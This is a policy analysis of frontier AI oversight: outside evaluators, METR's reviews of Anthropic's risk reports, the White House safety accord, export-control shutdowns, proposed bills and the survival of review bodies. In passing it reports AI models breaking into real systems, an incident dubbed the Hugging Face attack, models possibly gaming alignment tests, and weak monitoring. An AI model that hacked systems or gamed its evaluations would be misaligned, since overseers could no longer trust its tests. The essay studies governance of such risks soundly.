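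Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and workspace. METR has historically refused payment from AI developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free computing and access to models. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

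Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. It can't redact a finding from Apollo Research just because the finding is unfavorable, and both Apollo and Transluce are allowed to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. A delay makes sense when a report describes a security flaw that the developer hasn't fixed, but it could also postpone unfavorable findings until after a launch.

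The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling, because an unreleased model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behavior in such a model, it couldn't tell the public, but it will give its full, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

OpenAI can get rid of a critic by not renewing a short agreement. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The main weakness in Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is that a bank can't revoke a government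 supervisor's authority.

Critics have mostly complained about the limits on evaluators at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before talking in any depth with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, which could deter employees with something to report. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

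The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was narrower than any of these arrangements, because it concerned one incident that had already happened. METR and Redwood Research worked on site for six days, and METR published its findings. OpenAI later fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators. NPR doesn't link his dismissal to that work, but evaluators who rely on a few helpful employees can lose them at any time.

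### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the dangers of the models it had as of July 15, including Model 2, an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than its best public one. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as low, up from very low in its previous report.

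Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need in order to do serious harm undetected. Anthropic also claims that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the latter, it cites its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests. It also argues that its safeguards would probably catch much of the harmful behavior. But if a model did have such severe misalignment undetected, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that the harm would be mitigated.

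METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on October 20. The reviewers had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered employee-like access, and they relied only on the internal version of the report. They ran no tests and inspected no systems, so they were assessing a safety claim rather than a model or the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing its comments.

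Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement, because an argument that a model is too weak to do great harm gets less convincing as models become more capable. If Anthropic can't replace that argument with better evidence about alignment and safeguards, a future review could reach the opposite conclusion even if nothing at the company gets worse.

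Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they could warn readers of this without disclosing the examples. Readers still had to trust METR's judgment, but without the review they wouldn't have known that the public report gave too favorable a picture.

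### How much can outsiders judge?

METR's other reviews of Anthropic show a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. It found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

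In November, METR's team had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The team again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly said that AI was speeding up its research a lot, but not enough to double its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below a twofold speed-up, and the company acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

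Outside evaluators are good at finding specific problems, such as a miscounted answer, a gap in monitoring or a public statement that sounds more certain than the private one. Establishing that a model is safe is much harder, and more access won't necessarily make it possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. She also points out that companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could verify or refute.

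Criticism from an outside reviewer is therefore better evidence than approval. A good reviewer who finds a flaw in a developer's safety case has shown that the flaw exists, but one who finds nothing may have lacked a method for detecting the problem.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball summarizes its four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, give internal staff enough authority to prevent unauthorized hacking, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review its progress.

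The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company should have an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and a published timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

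A company that misses these dates breaks a promise but faces no set penalty. The pledges are voluntary, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding" without announcing any way to enforce it. Officials could complain in public or favor other companies for contracts, but they haven't committed to either. A company could make its promise enforceable by including it in its safety framework, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

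A company could also easily meet the deadline without achieving much. It could hire an auditor on December 31 and show the auditor very little, and the audit has no required completion date. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. None of their announced tasks is a general audit of whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, though their work may still be valuable.

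### Can publicity replace a veto?

Supporters of outside evaluation hope that a developer will fix a problem to keep it out of a published report. There is some evidence for this, and evaluators can have an effect even before they write anything. In a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. While collecting material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

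But publicity often comes too late to affect a release. METR's two autumn reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after the July 15 cutoff, while frontier developers were releasing a major model about every 110 days, according to a figure cited by Gomez and colleagues. By the time readers learn what a reviewer thought of one model, the company may be launching the next. Embedded evaluators could raise concerns earlier, during training, but they would do so privately.

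A published review also has to be clear enough for people to act on. If a reviewer honestly concludes that the risk is low but the evidence for this is inadequate, a company can quote only the first half. No public evidence shows that any METR review has stopped or delayed a release.

The earlier worked example, in which an advisory committee stopped about 25 percent of dangerous releases, shows how evaluators and a veto complement each other. Suppose that excellent evaluators make sure the committee always gets the evidence and understands it. The committee still objects only 80 percent of the time, and without a veto the company heeds half of its objections:

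| | No veto | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluators | 25% | 50% |
| Perfect evaluators | 40% | 80% |

If publicity also led the company to heed 70 percent of objections, the committee would stop 56 percent of dangerous releases even without a veto, slightly more than a committee with a veto but no evaluators. So publicity could replace a veto in some circumstances. But real evaluators are far from perfect, and the company is least likely to give in to bad publicity when it is under the most pressure to launch.

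Transluce's right to send its full findings to OpenAI's safety committee may matter more than its right to publish, because the committee can act before the public knows anything and the evaluators can tell it things that management may not have mentioned. Anthropic could copy this by having METR report directly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board's safety committee.

### Do auditors go easy on clients who pay them?

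The accord lets each company choose its own auditor. The experiment in Gujarat by Duflo and colleagues, described earlier, shows how badly this can work. When plants hired and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the reformed system, the plants' pollution fell by about 0.2 standard deviations.

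Credit ratings provide evidence from a very different industry. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

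The evidence from financial audits is more mixed. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid huge debts. But a 2002 study by Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors who earned higher fees from struggling companies were no less likely to warn that those companies might fail. One explanation is that auditors risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations if they approve bad accounts. Since Enron, American law has also restricted the consulting work they can do for the companies they audit and required a public board to inspect them. AI evaluators have reputations to protect too, but they have no comparable inspector or established standards.

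An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on a developer in other ways. METR needs access to do its work, and Anthropic could offer that access to someone else. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

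METR's reviews are some evidence that these ties haven't made it lenient. It repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, once when the company could have vetoed the review. Still, readers can't see the criticisms that a friendlier reviewer never thought to make. Most people with the expertise to judge frontier models have worked or socialized with those who build them, and excluding them all would leave evaluators who are independent but less likely to notice a flaw.

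Reforms like Gujarat's could keep the experts while making them less dependent on the companies. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, have someone else assign their auditors, and let a second group recheck a random sample of the findings. They could agree to this before December 31 without waiting for a law. Without such rules, a developer that dislikes its first auditor's report can hire someone else next time.

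## Can a government body stop a release?

Unlike an outside evaluator, a government can force a company to act. In June 2026, the US government caused Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for more than two weeks. It used export controls rather than the review process for AI models that President Trump had ordered ten days earlier.

### The classified test

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

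Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners". These are organizations, chosen jointly by the developer and the government, that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attacks.

The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify if it were bad at breaking into computers. The order also bars using its provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

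Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the system is voluntary but that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight. This is true only in the sense that the NSA must maintain its test and classify models whether or not companies like it. The order gives the NSA no right to see a model before release without the developer's consent.

The administration finalized the framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official who confirmed this gave no details, and the framework remains unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't check what participating companies agreed to do if the NSA finds something alarming.

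### Two models go offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it disabled both after receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the department cited national security and told Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". The ban included Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026), so it restricted internal use as well as sales.

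Anthropic argued that such a broad order forced it to switch the models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and said it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The legal basis for the June directive was export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without consulting the public, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of these controls on frontier models.

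The same department imposed and lifted the controls, and there is no public sign that an outside body reviewed either decision. Congress exempted export control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, but a company can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution.

This is the clearest case so far of an outside authority changing the deployment of a frontier model, but it is much weaker evidence that the authority judged the danger correctly. Anthropic's short notice didn't explain why the department changed its mind. If the company had added safeguards, the shutdown worked like a review that ended in approval with conditions. If the original order was a mistake, customers lost access to two models for more than two weeks for no good reason.

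Export controls are also a clumsy way to stop a release. The order was aimed at foreigners but affected everyone, apparently because Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreigners from Americans. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer that could do this could keep serving Americans under an identical order.

### Do developers already need approval?

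The Trump administration's order does not require approval before a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is therefore wrong, as a matter of law, to describe a bill that would require such approval as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the order's review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part.

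The description is more plausible as an account of how companies behave. Since June, every American developer has known that the Commerce Department can force a model off the market with a letter. A developer would be sensible to show officials a model first and wait if they object, even though no rule requires it. In the override model, the threat of a shutdown works like F, the legal penalty. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly calls the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications" in its full title.

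Some evidence suggests that companies keep officials informed. In August, for example, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it was delaying Astra. But this doesn't show that companies need officials' permission to release a model. Showing that approval is required in practice would take a documented case of a developer holding back a planned launch because officials objected. The June case doesn't qualify because Anthropic had already released both models.

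On the public evidence, American developers don't need permission to release a model, but they have good reason to fear releasing one against the administration's wishes.

### What can other authorities compel?

| Authority | Before release | After release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under Order 14409 | Voluntary access | No power to withdraw a model | None |
| US Commerce Department | Can require export licenses | Can cut off foreign users | Fines and prison |
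| EU AI Office | Can demand information, but gives no approval | Can test, restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Published framework | Incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Published framework | Incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| UK and US testing institutes | Voluntary access | Voluntary access | None |

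The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers written specifically for AI. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

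A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch in Europe. But the office can demand documents, test the model or hire independent experts to test it, and tell the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could face a $1.2 billion fine for refusing. California could fine the same company at most $1 million for each violation, which is unlikely to affect an important launch.

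The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The panel is probably the closest thing in current law to an independent review committee for frontier AI, but the Commission decides how to respond to its alerts. The AI Office has less influence over developers willing to stay out of the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

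Neither California nor New York can block a release under its frontier AI law. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without the ban.

The US and British AI testing institutes depend entirely on developers' cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, inherited agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI provide access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements didn't cover all frontier developers or require public disclosure of the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test a model, so it couldn't insist when Anthropic declined to submit one in September.

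### Bills in Congress

In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. That month, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board. By early December, three other proposals were competing for support, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

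| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to block | Emergency orders, in the July version | No release without a license | Commerce secretary can refuse a release or order an emergency halt |
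| Status | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would require tests before both internal use and public release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. These powers would apply at the stage when the Hugging Face attack happened.

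The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days, the figure cited earlier, would release about five in that time.

Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish a safety framework and arrange their first annual audit.

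Its definition of acceptable risk is permissive. A developer would have to reduce catastrophic risk only enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If officials simply compared expected harm with expected benefit, a developer could justify a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage by persuading them that the model would bring more than $10 billion in benefits. The developer would know the most about those benefits and would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

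The July bill's rules for outside assessors are better. An assessor would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer ignored. This would give assessors a strong reason to put objections in writing. However, a company could choose and pay the auditor for the separate annual audit, which checks whether the company follows its own framework. The same arrangement worked badly in Gujarat. An auditor could still want to be rehired, even though the bill would forbid the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other.

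A developer also needs a way to challenge a mistaken refusal. Companies can normally sue a federal agency unless Congress has removed that right, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But if a judge suspends an order during the case, the model may reach customers before anyone has decided whether it is safe. One solution would be to keep emergency orders in force for a few weeks while a court reviews them quickly.

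None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their draft text only on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will expire. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Political control and secrecy

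The president can dismiss both the NSA director and the Commerce secretary at will. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give most of its powers to an under secretary whom the Commerce secretary appoints (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). An administration could use such powers to protect a company it likes or punish one it doesn't.

In 2026, before the June order, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but without published reasons or an independent review, that is hard to rule out. An independent agency might be more trustworthy if the president couldn't dismiss its members at will.

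The government is also a customer. Three days after Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore helps to review models that it may want to use. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

Some secrecy is justified. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and attackers could learn from it which weaknesses the government worries about. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the evaluations before officials make the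 final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

This would be a real improvement, though the centers rely on contracts with the Defense Department and may not want to contradict it. The administration could also publish how many models it tested each year, how many qualified and how often a developer changed its plans, without revealing the test. It also needs to protect the information it collects. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems full of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

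### Staff and large companies

A regulator might not have many frontier models to review. If six developers each released one every 110 days and each review took 30 days, the regulator would usually have one or two models to examine at a time. Finding people who can understand the results would be harder. Defense One (2026) reported that the US Tech Force, a program to recruit technical talent, had brought in only ten employees by late May, six months after its launch.

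Congress could pay for more staff. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes a predecessor of FRONTIER. That draft proposed $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from developers and salaries above the normal federal scale. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, argues that the July bill did too little to set up the office that would run the new system. Staffing matters even more for the SAFE AI Act because the government would do the testing itself.

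FRONTIER's July version applies the licensed assessments only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This largely avoids a problem that critics of regulation often raise, which is that it protects large companies because they can afford lawyers and compliance teams that a startup can't. But a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a dangerous model and had no revenue would be exempt from the assessments, and even from the duty to publish a framework. A spending threshold alone would cover such a laboratory without burdening small companies.

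Order 14409 could favor large firms in another way. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the government helps choose which companies get early access to powerful models. A bank that becomes a trusted partner can repair its software before a smaller competitor has seen the model. The Federation of American Scientists recommends public criteria for choosing partners, which would at least let excluded companies see why they weren't chosen.

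### Rivals, foreign developers and open weights

OpenAI's safety committee can hold back OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. If it delays a launch, customers may switch to a rival whose model is just as dangerous. The delay then costs OpenAI money but does little to protect the public, and executives will have a better argument for ignoring the committee's next objection.

A regulator can reduce this problem by applying the same standard to every developer. In the earlier example, complying with the committee cost a company 100 and the expected loss from an override was 60, so the company overrode it. Suppose that 70 of the 100 came from customers who would leave for rivals. If the rivals had to wait too, complying would cost 30, and the company would comply. The cost would fall by less if a rival's model had already passed, because customers could still switch to it.

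This may help explain why a developer would welcome regulation. In September, OpenAI endorsed FRONTIER's mandatory audits, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The company may also believe that audits would make AI safer, or expect to pass them easily. The September accord already gives six companies some common commitments, but it is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that keeps its promises therefore can't make the others do the same.

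A national regulator has little control over developers abroad. The United States could fine a foreign company that has American offices or customers, and could stop American cloud providers from hosting its models. But it has no practical way to stop a company in China from publishing a model's weights online, or to remove the copies that Americans have downloaded.

The June shutdown worked because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on computers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published their weights, the Commerce Department's letter would have come too late, and American export rules generally don't apply to software that is already public. FRONTIER's July version partly addresses this by listing publishing weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment, even if the developer already offers the model through an app. The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some documentation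 rules unless they pose systemic risk.

Foreign open-weight models also limit how much time a regulator can gain. If they trail American models by six months, for example, a permanent ban on a dangerous American model would keep its abilities from the public for only six months. That delay could still help against hacking, because hospitals and banks could use the time to fix their software. It would help less against biological weapons, since vaccines and other defenses usually take longer to develop.

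Opponents of a ban argue that it would give foreign developers a chance to catch up. That depends on what the government bans. If the government stopped only the public release, the American company could keep using the model for its own research and might lose little of its lead. But the dangers of internal use would remain.

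## How long do review bodies last, and what ends them?

A committee can constrain a developer only while it exists, has members and can meet. Political scientists have measured how long American federal agencies last, and their estimates differ widely.

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* compared the agencies in the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15 percent) no longer existed in 1973. Some accounts compare the 27 with 421, a total that includes agencies founded after 1923. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed, which is 59 percent, although the article reports 62 percent.

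The main reason for the disagreement is that Kaufman counted agencies at only two dates. If the government founded 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1960, his method would show 40 new agencies and no closures. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure.

Lewis counted an agency as closed if it changed its name, location and functions, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining functions. The 59 percent figure therefore overstates how often the government stops doing something. But the definition suits review bodies well, since a committee that moves into a department may keep its work but lose its independence.

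Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to study how an agency's risk of closing changes with age. They excluded temporary agencies and some others, leaving 398, of which 227 had closed. The risk was low in the first year, peaked at around five years and then mostly fell, though some of their models put the peak as early as the second year or as late as the twelfth. This pattern doesn't fit an older theory that new agencies are in the most danger because they haven't yet won allies, or another that implied the danger grows as the politicians who founded an agency leave office.

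Their explanation is that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is failing or disobedient, and that closing one is expensive and hard to undo. The expense may also explain why closures were more common when the federal budget was healthier, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. A federal AI regulator founded in 2027 would be five years old in 2032, under a president who may have had no part in creating it.

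Both studies excluded bodies that only give advice, so they are a rough guide to how long review committees last. Advisory committees have few staff and small budgets, and are probably easier to close.

### What an annual risk adds up to

If a body faces the same risk of closure, r, every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)^n. Small differences in the annual risk matter a lot over two decades:

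| Annual risk of closure | Survive 5 years | Survive 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33% (Kaufman's agencies) | 98% | 94% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% |
| 3.8% (Lewis's agencies) | 82% | 46% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% |

The rate for Lewis's agencies is his 251 closures divided by the 6,550 years of agency life in his data. A constant rate is a simplification, because the risk depends on politics as well as age. Lewis found that the risk of closure was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had less power to block a closure.

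### Four ways to end or empty a review body

Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal closures. They thought politicians rarely keep an agency but make it useless. Of the four bodies below, only the first would clearly count as closed.

| Body | Origin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Statute, 1972 | Congress cut off its money in 1995 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order, 2021 | Officials dismissed all its members in January 2025 |
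| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Statute, 2004 | The president dismissed three of its four members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum |
| Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices | Health department, 1964 | The health secretary replaced all 17 members in June 2025 |

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and closed the office the next year, officially to trim Congress's own budget. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many of them also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care, which were outside its original remit. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the full House never passed that bill, and the office remains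 closed.

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacks, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to American officials' email. It was investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, and it has published no report on that hacking. A similar board would be a natural choice to investigate an AI incident such as the Hugging Face attack, but if it were founded by executive order, a president could dismiss its members just as easily.

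The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counterterrorism programs respect people's rights. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. After the president dismissed members of the board, two of them sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that he could remove them only for cause. The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended that ruling in July. In mid-November 2026, James (2026) was still urging the court, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, to side with the members.

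The board kept working after it lost its quorum. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported in April that the one remaining member, a former official from Trump's first term, had issued a report supporting a major surveillance program. A spokesperson said that rules the full board adopted in 2024 allow staff reports without a quorum. Those rules let some oversight continue when seats are empty, but they also let a president who has dismissed critics from the board benefit from a report under its name.

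The vaccine committee advises the government on who should get which vaccines, and federal law ties insurance coverage to its recommendations. After the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced the members, medical groups sued. A federal court in Massachusetts suspended 13 of the new appointments and a cut in recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11, according to Mealey's *Government Appeals Stay Of Changes To Vaccine Schedule, Advisory Committee Makeup* (2026). *Issues a Preliminary Injunction*, a summary by the public health association AzPHA, reports that the judge objected to how Kennedy had made his decisions, not to their scientific merit. The new members had not gone through the usual vetting, and the court found strong evidence that the committee violated the federal law on advisory committees.

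The government appealed, and in June 2026 the Department of Justice complained in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The complaint has some merit, because suspending appointments that a court considers unlawful doesn't bring back the old members' expertise and may leave nobody to give advice.

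Replacing the members is probably the most dangerous of the four methods for a committee that approves AI models. When a government appoints friendlier members, the approvals continue and look the same as before, whereas the public knows that nobody is checking if the government closes the committee.

### How much legal protection helps

The usual legal protections for a public body are a founding statute, fixed terms for its members, limits on removing them and a separate source of money, each of which addresses a different threat.

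A statute makes formal closure harder, because Congress has to act. Lewis found that agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to close as those founded by executive action. Some of that difference may come from the support that got the statute passed. A statute also doesn't guarantee money or members, as the technology office and the privacy board show.

Fixed terms protect members from a president who would rather not renew them, but they also expire. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) described how the privacy board also had only one member in early 2017, after the others left and nobody replaced them. Terms can also run out during a lawsuit. Under the order in the U.S. District Court's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), Edward Felten, one of the two members who sued, could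 stay only until January 29, 2026. The case was on hold that day while the courts waited for a Supreme Court ruling, so even if he wins now, it will be too late to return him to his seat. A rule that members stay until the Senate confirms a successor would prevent both problems, though it would not stop a president from firing them.

Separate funding protects a review body from a hostile legislature but not from a hostile executive. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, not from Congress's yearly budget, yet the Trump administration tried to shrink it through mass layoffs. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument* (2026) describes the dispute as one over whether the executive can, without a change in the law, disable an agency that Congress created. The appeals court later declined to let the administration immediately lay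 off about half of the remaining staff and sent the plan to a lower court for review (Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). Funding fully protects a review body only if someone other than the executive also controls how the money is spent, as the trustees of Meta's Oversight Board do.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Limits on removal used to be the strongest of these protections. For 90 years, under a precedent called *Humphrey's Executor*, Congress could stop a president from firing the heads of many independent agencies without a good reason. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

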